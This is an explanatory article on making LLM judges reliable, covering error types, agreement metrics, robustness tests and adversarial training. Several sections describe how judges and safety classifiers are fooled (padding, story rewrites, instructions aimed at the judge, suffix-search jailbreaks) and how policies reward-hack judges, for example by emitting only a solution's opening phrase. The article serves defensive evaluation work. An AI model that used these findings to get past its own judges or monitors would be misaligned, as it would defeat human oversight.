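# Making LLM judges reliable: adversarial training, uncertainty estimates and human review of critical judgements

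## What an LLM judge does and how its verdicts go wrong

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares, or approves or rejects the output of another system. Developers use LLM judges because the alternatives are expensive or crude. Human experts can weigh a long answer against several criteria at once, but they are slow and costly, and they do not always agree. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words that an output shares with a reference text, are cheap and repeatable but miss most of what makes an explanation good or bad. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the LLM judge as an attempt to match the experts' attention to context at a cost closer to that of the metrics.

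For judges that must work under hostile conditions, their survey also proposes adversarial training, uncertainty estimates and human oversight of critical decisions. How much each one helps depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes, which depends on how the judge works.

### What goes in and what comes out

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes judging as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, a reference. It can return a result, an explanation of the result, and feedback on how to improve the item. In practice, the developer puts all the inputs into one prompt. A simple template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains an instruction to act as an expert evaluator, three criteria (helpfulness, accuracy and clarity), the user's question, the response, and a reply format with the reasoning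 first and then a whole number from 1 to 10. The judge continues the text, and a small program extracts the number.

That last step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. As Gu and colleagues point out, "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" express the same verdict, but a simple matching rule may detect only one. Developers can prevent this by letting the model generate only tokens that fit a fixed schema, though the restriction can distort the output and lower its quality.

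Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, distinguished three formats that most later work still uses.

- **Scoring one output.** The judge sees a single answer and gives it a score or a yes/no verdict. This suits a stream of answers that each need a decision. It can miss small differences in quality, and absolute scores tend to shift when the developer replaces the judge model.
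- **Comparing two outputs.** The judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. Verdicts in this format tend to agree better with human ones, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems: 10 systems make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950. A comparison also leaves open whether either answer is acceptable. The better of two unsafe answers is still unsafe.
- **Checking against a reference answer.** The prompt includes a model solution. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade mathematics, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. In one example GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately; the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

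A reference answer may not be the only correct one. The grading prompt in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) includes this caveat and presents the reference as an example of a response worth 4 points out of 5, so that a better response can score higher.

Changing the format can change a judge's verdict, even with the same model and criteria. For example, a judge may score answer A 5 and answer B 4, then prefer B when comparing them side by side. Li and colleagues note that judges can also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

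A second distinction concerns the model itself. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, usually with reasons. A discriminative judge reads the same material and returns only a number, from an output layer trained for that purpose. Many reward models, the judges whose scores serve as the training signal for another model, are of the discriminative type. The line between the two is not sharp, because a developer can also extract a number from a generative judge. One way is to put a yes/no question, read off the probability that the model assigns to each word as the next token, and compute

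score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75, but the verdict does not necessarily have a 75% chance of being right.

Generative judges write reasons that a human reviewer can check, but they may be easier to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which simple patterns in the text fooled generative judges of mathematical answers, while discriminative judges resisted them.

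### Where developers rely on the verdicts

LLM judges were first used on a large scale in benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues built MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and used GPT-4 to compare chat assistants on it. They reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. When a judge makes an error in a benchmark, a system ends up in the wrong place in the ranking.

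In training, the judge's verdict serves as a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, produces several answers, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge accepts a bad answer, training makes that answer more likely too.

A third use of LLM judges is moderation. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes two approaches, which are to give a general model the written safety policy in its prompt or to fine-tune a smaller model on labelled safety data. Gu and colleagues mention a test on Reddit posts in which an LLM was good at leaving permitted posts alone but had trouble with complicated rules.

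Judges now also approve actions, where mistakes can be harder to correct than in a benchmark. A deleted production database, for example, may be unrecoverable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that allows or blocks a coding agent's actions, such as running a shell command, instead of asking the user to approve them. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, and a second stage reasons at length only about the actions the first has flagged. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of the company's plans have used this mode by default since August 14, 2026, although the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

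### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A judge that passes or fails outputs can make a wrong acceptance, which is passing an output that the human standard fails, or a wrong rejection, which is failing an output that the human standard passes. The usual statistical names, false positive and false negative, cause confusion because writers disagree about which outcome is "positive". Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a bad response that earns a reward, which is a wrong acceptance, while Anthropic uses it for a harmless action that the classifier blocks, which is a wrong rejection.

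Suppose a health-information assistant has produced 10,000 answers, of which 500 are unsafe by the standard of the physicians responsible for it. An LLM judge screens them all, passing 10% of the unsafe answers and rejecting 5% of the safe ones. It therefore wrongly accepts 0.10 × 500 = 50 answers and wrongly rejects 0.05 × 9,500 = 475.

| | Judge rejects | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
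| Unsafe answers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Safe answers | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The judge is right on 9,475 of the 10,000 answers, an accuracy of 94.75%. A rule that passed every answer would be right 95% of the time and let through all 500 unsafe ones, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when bad outputs are rare. Slightly more than half of the answers the judge rejects are safe, and about one in 180 of the answers it passes is unsafe.

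The share of errors that are wrong acceptances depends as much on the mix of cases as on the judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, that share was roughly 60–65% for the three best judges. In the invented example it is below 10%, even though the judge is twice as likely to misjudge an unsafe answer as a safe one, because there are so many more safe answers.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

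*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly good or bad. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something in the question or the output, such as a topic, a format or a keyword. Gupta and Joshi single out exploitable errors, a dangerous subset of the systematic ones. These are wrong acceptances whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. A judge that rejects correct answers in an unusual format makes a systematic error, but not an exploitable one, because triggering it earns no reward.

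The same 50 wrong acceptances could be of any of these kinds.

Suppose first that the judge's errors are random and independent on each reading. Taking the majority of three readings then cuts the chance of passing an unsafe answer from 10% to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, so the judge passes 14 unsafe answers instead of 50. Wrong rejections fall from 475 to about 69. Repeated readings may be unnecessary for comparing whole systems. If *u* is the share of unsafe answers, a judge that reads each answer once passes a share of 0.95 − 0.85*u*. The errors shrink the difference between two assistants' pass rates by 15% but don't change their order, and anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can solve for *u*.

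If all 50 answers recommend the same unsafe combination of medicines and the judge's criteria don't mention it, the judge can pass them every time, however often it reads them. It needs information about the combination, from a line in the criteria, a reference answer or labelled examples in its training data. Adding different judges helps only to the extent that they have the information the first one lacks, and often they lack it too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for correlated votes, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), those ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

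Developers can sometimes cancel a systematic error without retraining the judge. Judges that compare two answers tend to favour one position, and this still happens in recent models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. To correct for this bias, Zheng and colleagues asked once in each order and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed. Repeating the question in the same order does not correct it.

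Finally, suppose the judge passes unsafe answers that have an assured, professional tone, and 50 of the 500 have it. The table is the same as before, but the 10% depends on how often the assistant's unsafe answers use that tone as well as on the judge's weakness. If the developer then trains the assistant against this judge, unsafe answers in that tone earn rewards and become more common, so the percentage rises. This requires no intention to cheat, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. Egashira and colleagues showed in controlled experiments that such errors can ruin training even when they are rare at the start. A hostile user can also look for features that make the judge pass unsafe answers, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many safety judges performed close to chance on outputs obtained by attacks.

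Adding a line to the criteria would deal with this tone, but the policy could still learn another trigger. The developer has to keep testing the judge on the policy's current outputs or remove the part of the judge's input that carries the trigger. For example, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the input to its action classifier, so the classifier decides on each command without the agent's justifications for it.

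### The three remedies that Gu and colleagues propose

Gu and colleagues make this proposal in one sentence of section 7.3 of their survey, in a chapter on future work. They call for "adversarial training techniques tailored to judgment tasks", robust methods of quantifying uncertainty, and human-in-the-loop systems to oversee critical decisions. They do not say which kinds of error each remedy should address or how the three should work together. It is still reasonable to want more than one remedy, because none of the methods Gupta and Joshi reviewed for coping with judge errors in training had been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors at once.

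Adversarial training means training the judge on correctly labelled inputs that were built or found to make it err. It targets exploitable errors, but it can also fix other systematic errors once someone has found examples of them. For the judge that favours confident prose, the training data would include unsafe answers in a confident tone, labelled unsafe. It would also need safe answers in the same tone, or the judge might learn to reject the tone itself. Adversarial training does little for random errors, because they have no feature for the judge to learn, and it doesn't guarantee protection against triggers that nobody has discovered yet.

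Uncertainty estimates work best on unstable or borderline verdicts, where adversarial training helps least. If a verdict changes from one reading to the next, or the probability of "Yes" is near one half, the system can withhold the verdict and pass the case on. These estimates are weaker at catching confident mistakes, which different judges may share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three LLM judges on 84 cases that a decision model, a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, had confidently got wrong. The LLM judges repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats were expected. Twelve of the 84 cases came from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and physicians had been unanimous on all twelve, so differences of medical opinion do not explain those errors. Exploitable errors may be even harder to catch with uncertainty estimates,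 because training pushes a policy towards the outputs that the judge scores highest.

Human reviewers can in principle catch any kind of error, because a human standard defines which acceptances and rejections are wrong. But they can only catch errors in the answers they read. If physicians reread all 925 rejected answers in the example and make no mistakes, they rescue 475 safe ones but find none of the 50 unsafe answers that went out to users. Those are among the 9,075 answers the judge passed, and a physician reading these at random would go through about 180 for each unsafe one found. Someone therefore has to choose which passed answers to review. Choosing by the judge's own uncertainty, the obvious method, steers reviewers away from the errors it made confidently.

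## Measuring a judge against human labels, on ordinary and hostile inputs

In the health-assistant example, 500 of the 10,000 answers are unsafe and the judge passes 10% of them. The developer of a real judge knows neither figure. To estimate them, the developer asks people to label a sample of answers and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. Errors in the labels make the estimate less accurate, and it applies only to outputs like those in the sample.

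### Writing the rule and labelling the cases

Annotators need a written rule before they start, or they will disagree for reasons unrelated to the judge. The rule for the health assistant has to cover awkward cases, such as an answer that gives the right dose of a medicine but omits a dangerous interaction. The choice of rule can also change how well a judge scores. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, annotators scored outputs from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and 3 or more counted as harmful. Because they scored compliance, instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A judge meant to flag only workable instructions would score badly against these labels even if it made no mistakes.

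Several people should then label each case without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. For *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) first trained annotators on examples with agreed labels, then required them to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks. Three annotators graded each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer.

A random sample contains few unsafe answers, which makes the judge's rate of wrong acceptance hard to estimate. Among 200 random answers from the health assistant, about 10 would be unsafe. If the judge passed one of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of wrong acceptance would run from under 1% to about 45%. If it passed 50 of 500 unsafe answers, the interval would be roughly 8% to 13%. The developer therefore needs a test set with a much larger share of unsafe answers than the assistant normally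 produces. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend equal numbers of each class and outputs from several models, but they admit that this is difficult when nobody knows the labels in advance. If the developer labels only the answers that an existing judge has flagged, the test set will contain none of the unsafe answers that judge missed.

### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who both call nearly everything safe will agree on most cases, whatever the answers contain. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

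κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of "safe" and "unsafe" labels but assigned them independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In the example, the judge agrees with the physicians on 94.75% of answers. The physicians call 5% of answers unsafe and the judge rejects 9.25%, so

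P_e = 0.05 × 0.0925 + 0.95 × 0.9075 = 0.867,

and κ = (0.9475 − 0.867) / (1 − 0.867), or about 0.61. The rule that passes every answer has a kappa of 0, despite its 95% accuracy. A common scale, which Han and colleagues also use, calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement. The label says nothing about whether 50 unsafe answers are acceptable.

Kappa also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe answers. A judge with the same two error rates would have a kappa of 0.85 if half of the answers were unsafe, but 0.25 if 1% were. A developer who measures kappa on a balanced test set therefore can't expect the same value in use, and comparing kappas from different test sets is risky. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe answers rejected and the share of safe answers passed. Here it is (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925, whatever the mix. Balanced accuracy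 is equivalent to Youden's J, which is the sum of those two shares minus 1. In the example, J is 0.85, which is also the factor by which the judge's errors shrink a difference between two assistants' pass rates, so either measure is good for choosing a judge to compare systems.

Balanced accuracy is less clearly the right metric for choosing a judge to filter outputs. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 83 of 1,000 outputs broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 good outputs, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and, calculated from these counts, higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38). A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A catches 16 more violations than B but wrongly flags 64 more good outputs. Which judge is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so the developer of a filter should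 look at both the share of violations caught and the share of good outputs wrongly flagged. Collot and colleagues object that two numbers may not give a clear winner, but in this case there isn't one until someone has decided how to weigh the two errors.

Agreement also tends to fall as the labels become finer. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short science answers. When they increased the number of labels from two to five, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and kappa from 0.51 to 0.34. If the only decision is whether to release an answer, two labels may be enough.

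### How well people agree, and how 54 judges compare

Agreement between people is a useful reference point for the judge. A judge with a kappa of 0.61 against each of two physicians is doing about as well as a third physician if the two have a kappa of 0.6 with each other, but much worse than a physician if they have 0.9.

Han and colleagues tested 54 models as judges against three human annotators, whose average kappa between pairs was 0.801. The first test required a correlation of at least 0.80 between the judge's scores and the average human score, and 36 models passed. Correlation ignores constant bias, so a judge that marks every answer down by the same amount can correlate perfectly with people and still give the wrong grades. The second test therefore used each judge's average kappa with the three annotators, which could be at most one standard deviation below the average for human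 pairs. Only 27 models passed both tests. GPT-4o passed the first with a correlation of 0.818 but failed the second with a kappa of 0.728.

The exact pass mark deserves little weight because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and the pass/fail results do not strictly follow kappa. Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754. Reporting the judge's kappa next to the human kappa is more informative.

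Four of the models agreed with the annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813. Han and colleagues leave open whether these judges are more reliable than people or are oversimplifying. Another possible explanation is that each annotator makes some individual mistakes, so a judge whose verdicts are close to the average opinion can agree with each annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. That agreement doesn't show that the judge is better than a panel of experts. All of these judges also had a reference answer to compare with, which a judge of open-ended health advice usually lacks.

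### Changing the style, the format and the source of the outputs

A judge's high kappa on ordinary outputs may fall under a distribution shift, when the cases it later grades differ from those in the test. One way to check is to change something about the labelled outputs that should not affect the verdict, then run the judge again.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four openly available safety judges on 100 outputs, half of them unsafe. They had another model rewrite each output as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. A person labelled the rewritten outputs without seeing the original labels and agreed with them in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting rarely changed whether an output was safe. The researchers also tested three hostile additions to the outputs, which left the harmful content in place. The table gives the share of unsafe outputs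 that each judge labelled safe.

| Judge | Original | Story style | Instruction to the judge | Harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 50% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage rests on 50 unsafe outputs, so a change of two points is a single output, but the big changes are far larger than that. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four on the original outputs and the worst when harmless padding was added, because it passed every output. The story style involved no attempt to deceive, yet it tripled the number of unsafe outputs that the HarmBench classifier accepted. With the same style, Llama Guard 3 passed slightly fewer unsafe outputs but wrongly rejected 18% of the safe ones, up from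 12%.

The relabelling step is important. Deng and colleagues found that automatically replacing words with synonyms hurt their grader more than any other change they tried. But when they looked at individual cases, they saw that some replacements had changed the answer's meaning or broken its grammar. Part of the apparent loss may therefore have come from the grader correctly grading answers that had become worse.

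In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released software that generates such tests automatically. It can change an output's layout, paraphrase it, or make it longer or shorter. It can also rewrite a good output so that it breaks the rule, in which case the verdict should change. None of the four judges they tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, the judges scored lowest on average when only the layout had changed, for example through extra blank lines.

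These tests were too small to rank the judges. On 16 records of agents' work in which the software had planted violations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 11 and the other three judges on 14 each. The 95% intervals, about 41–89% and 62–98%, overlap heavily. Reviewers also had to correct 14 of the 16 generated records before using them, so automatically generated records still need human checks.

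A different shift occurs when somebody attacks the system whose outputs the judge reads. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models by five methods. These ranged from asking directly to searching for suffixes, trying many altered versions of the request and having a second model rewrite it. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs: 2,370 were labelled by the researchers and 4,272 by outside annotators. (The 6,442 in the paper's introduction appears to be a slip.)

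On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four safety judges averaged between 50% and 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Changing the threshold for calling an output harmful would not have made them reliable. One judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.64 on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful output gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A panel of judges could not replace human labels either, because on several kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

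The judges would probably be more accurate on everything an attacked model writes than the "coin flip" in the title suggests. The researchers only labelled outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved the annotators from reading thousands of plain refusals, but those are also the easiest outputs to classify. The annotators labelled only 1,437 of the flagged outputs, or 22%, as harmful (the paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages). The harmless half of the balanced subset therefore consists entirely of outputs that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

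The flagged outputs still matter because researchers count them as successful attacks. When an attack tries many variants until a judge flags one, some of its apparent successes will be the judge's errors. In one comparison, this kind of attack had the highest success rate until the researchers corrected for judge error, and then it had the lowest.

### Attacks on the judge and defences in its prompt

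*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks by people who write the answer being judged but cannot change the judge's prompt. Its test framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. Eight of the attacks use fixed manipulations, such as fake reasoning or instructions addressed to the judge, and the other seven use a search to find an effective change. Each test starts from a poor answer whose defects a person has confirmed.

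The strongest attack, a combination of several fixed manipulations, had a success rate of 94.6% when judges scored a single answer and 51.1% when they compared it with a good reference answer. For single answers, an attack succeeded if it raised the score by any amount that better content did not explain, even if the answer would still have failed. GPT-5's scores rose in 82.8% of cases across seven attacks, but the average effect was only about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparisons, the rate includes mistakes that the judge would have made without any attack. Neither rate therefore measures how many bad answers get through. To measure that, a developer has to test at the threshold the judge will use, with and without the attack.

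The wording of the judge's prompt greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. When Llama-3.1-8B judged translations, the average success rate of three attacks was 1.1% with one widely used template and 42.8% with another. No template was best for every model, and the one with the 1.1% rate on Llama-3.1-8B gave Mistral-7B its worst result, 61.7%.

Li and colleagues also built a template by changing one component at a time and keeping the version that best resisted an attack. It cut Mistral-7B's average to 17.5%. They report that it consistently beats the existing templates, but OpenChat-3.5, the model they tuned it on, averaged 6.1% with the new template and 2.1% with the best existing one. A result for one combination of model and template is weak evidence about another, so the developer should repeat the test after changing either.

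The comparison of the eight defences used translation, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence. In the matched test for structured formatting, the success rate without a defence was 66%.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Ordinary function kept | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block text that a language model finds improbable | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two probability calculations |
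| The same check on sections of the text | 21.7% | 40.0% | One calculation per section, plus one |
| Ask an LLM whether the text is an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% | One LLM call |
| Split the text into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% | No extra call |
| Mark where the answer begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% | No extra call |
| Repeat the instruction after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% | No extra call |
| Warn the judge about manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% | No extra call |
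| Separate instructions and answer by structured formatting | 59.8% | 84.1% | No extra call |

For the three defences that block text, "ordinary function kept" is the share of harmless inputs they let through. For the other five, it measures how well they preserve the judge's normal scores.

Marking off the answer, repeating the instruction and warning the judge did almost no harm but had no measurable benefit. The defences that stopped attacks also did a lot of damage. The LLM detector had the best overall balance, yet it blocked a third of harmless inputs. At that rate it would block about 3,170 of the health assistant's 9,500 safe answers, compared with the 475 that the judge wrongly rejects. The results varied considerably between languages. A detector tuned to health answers might do better, but its developer would have to show that by testing it on harmless answers as well as hostile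 ones.

None of these attackers adapted to the defence they faced. In a small case study of a commercial judging service, Li and colleagues tried six ready-made attacks on one flawed answer, and its score changed only slightly. A search guided by the service's own scores did not reliably raise the score either, but adding irrelevant text to the result made the overall score vary between about 4 and 8 out of 10. A single answer doesn't show how common this weakness is, but it does show that resisting a list of known attacks is weak evidence of resisting an attacker who keeps trying.

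### How many hostile cases a test needs

Suppose the judge rejects every unsafe answer in a hostile test set. How low its true rate of wrong acceptance must be depends on the number of cases. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no wrong acceptance in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Unsafe cases, none passed | 95% upper bound on wrong acceptance |
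|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

To claim with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of unsafe answers, a developer needs to test it on 299 unsafe answers without a single wrong acceptance. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the claim requires 473 answers. When there are no wrong acceptances in n cases, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. The test set should also contain safe answers with the same hostile features, because a judge that rejected everything would score perfectly on the unsafe ones.

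The formula assumes independent cases. Writing 30 unsafe answers in ten wordings each gives 300 tests, but if the judge's verdict depends mainly on the underlying answer, those tests provide little more information than 30 independent cases, for which the bound is 9.5%.

The bound also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the attacks the claim covers. WildGuard passed 2% of unsafe outputs that contained an instruction to the judge and 100% of those with harmless padding. A developer who tested only the first type would miss the weakness to padding, however many outputs they tested. Mixing several kinds of attack in one test does not solve this. If 299 cases are spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind has about 30, so its bound is again near 9.5%. The average over all ten is the wrong figure to rely on, because an attacker will use the kind that works best. The test gives no bound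 for kinds of attack it leaves out.

Even a correct bound on the error rate applies only to a single attempt. If each attempt has a 0.9% chance of getting past the judge and an attacker can submit 100 independent variants, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.991^100, or about 60%. Limiting the number of attempts can therefore matter as much as further improving the judge.

Finally, the test cases must not have been used to build the judge. If a developer finds three wrong acceptances, trains the judge on them and then finds none on the same 299 cases, they cannot claim a wrong-acceptance rate below 1% until they get the same result on 299 new cases.

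## Adversarial training with examples built by rule

A developer whose hostile tests have turned up wrong acceptances can train the judge on similar examples with the correct verdicts attached. The method comes from image classification, where Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ].

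θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. S(x) is the set of altered inputs that the model should still label correctly, such as all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount. The inner step searches this set for the version with the highest loss. The outer step adjusts θ to lower the loss on that version, and training alternates between the two steps.

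With images, the inner search is fairly easy. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, moves back to the nearest allowed image if it has left S(x), and repeats. The label stays correct because the changes are too small to matter to a person.

### Why judges need a different kind of search

Words are discrete, so a program can't improve a text by small steps as it can a picture. A small edit can also change the correct verdict. Adding one zero to a dose may make a safe health answer dangerous, while rewording every sentence may not affect its safety. The number of changed characters is therefore a poor way to define S(x).

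A judge that compares answers makes a mistake only when it ranks the worse one higher, so to find a mistake the developer needs a pair of answers and has to know which is better. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks designed for ordinary text classifiers on a reward model, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. Replacing words with synonyms produced a wrong ranking on 18.8% of the test prompts, but never a clearly bad answer that still scored above average. Changing the style of the text never worked. One likely reason is that a good answer is usually still good after light edits, so the judge has few chances to make a mistake.

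Bukharin and colleagues went on to train a model that searches for failures, but a developer can also build adversarial examples by a fixed rule. The rule has to produce examples whose correct verdict follows from how they were made. It replaces the inner search, and the outer step becomes ordinary training on a larger dataset. This takes less compute, but it covers only the weaknesses that the rule represents.

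### Training a judge to reject empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that compare a response with a reference answer and reply YES or NO. They had seen a training run collapse when the policy learned to write only the opening phrase of a solution, which its judge accepted about 90% of the time. They then tested judges on ten responses that contained no answer and should all have been rejected. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock phrases that introduce a solution. Across five sets of reasoning and mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6%.

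To build a more resistant judge, Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 graded examples that another team had published. Each contains a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. One such sentence is just a statement that the problem requires the mode, median and average of some donations.

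Nobody has to label these examples by hand, because the first sentence of a worked solution rarely contains the answer. A good health answer, however, may well begin with its conclusion, for example that the user should not combine two medicines. If the developer of the health judge labelled such sentences as failures, the judge would learn to reject correct short answers. People would have to confirm that the shortened answers were empty, or the developer would need another way to make failing examples.

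Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on all 180,000 examples to minimise

L = −Σ log P(y | q, o, a*),

where q is the question, o the response, a* the reference answer and y the correct verdict. If the model gives NO a probability of 0.9 on an empty response, that example adds 0.11 to the loss. If it gives NO only 0.1, the example adds 2.30. Training therefore changes the model most where it would have accepted an empty response. The examples stay the same throughout, and the model sees each one once.

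This training produced two judges, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, named after their number of parameters in billions. The researchers checked that none of the ten test responses appeared in the training data. The table shows how often each judge accepted the test responses. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set of questions.

| Judge | Training for this task | Average wrong acceptance | Worst case |
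|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | The same, plus 20,000 empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM-32B | The same, plus 20,000 empty answers | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Multi-sub RM is the right baseline for Master-RM-7B because the two share a base model, a prompt and 160,000 training examples. Compared with that baseline, adding the empty answers cut the average from 1.1% to 0.1%, a much smaller change than a comparison with Qwen2.5-72B would suggest. Multi-sub RM never exceeded 0.5% on four of the five sets of questions, so there was little room to improve on those. Nearly all the benefit was on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The 32B model has no similar baseline, so the table doesn't show how much the added examples helped it.

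Training on opening sentences also made the judge better at rejecting blank responses, so it learned something more general than the sentences it had seen. It accepted blank responses 0.1% of the time on NaturalReasoning, compared with 11.5% for Multi-sub RM. But none of the ten test responses contained an answer, whereas the harmless padding that made WildGuard pass every unsafe output surrounds a complete harmful answer. A judge could learn to reject empty responses without learning to catch harmful answers surrounded by padding.

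#### Did the judge become too strict?

Adding 20,000 examples that all have the verdict NO could make a judge reject too many responses. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts on 500 ordinary responses with the majority verdict of five of the paper's authors. Master-RM-7B had a kappa of 0.90 with these labels and Multi-sub RM had 0.91, a difference too small to be meaningful with 500 cases. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges that use a reference answer, Master-RM-7B was slightly less accurate than Multi-sub RM (94.5% against 95.0%), but more accurate on the harder version (84.4% against 82.5%).

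These results make a large loss of accuracy unlikely, but they don't rule out a shift towards rejection, because Zhao and colleagues did not report wrong rejections separately. If half of the 500 responses were correct, a kappa of 0.90 would mean that the judge disagreed with the human labels on 25 of them. Kappa would be the same whether all 25 were correct responses that the judge rejected, which would be 10% of the correct ones, or incorrect responses that it accepted.

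#### Reasoning, voting and removing the question

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, and taking the majority of several verdicts, would avoid the need for training. Zhao and colleagues tested the two together on four general-purpose models, with five verdicts per response. The average rate of wrong acceptance fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate rose for both Qwen models, from 12.8% to 87.6% for the smaller one. The two Llama models mostly improved, although the larger one got worse on GSM8K. Reasoning and voting were not tested separately, so the results don't show which of them caused the increases.

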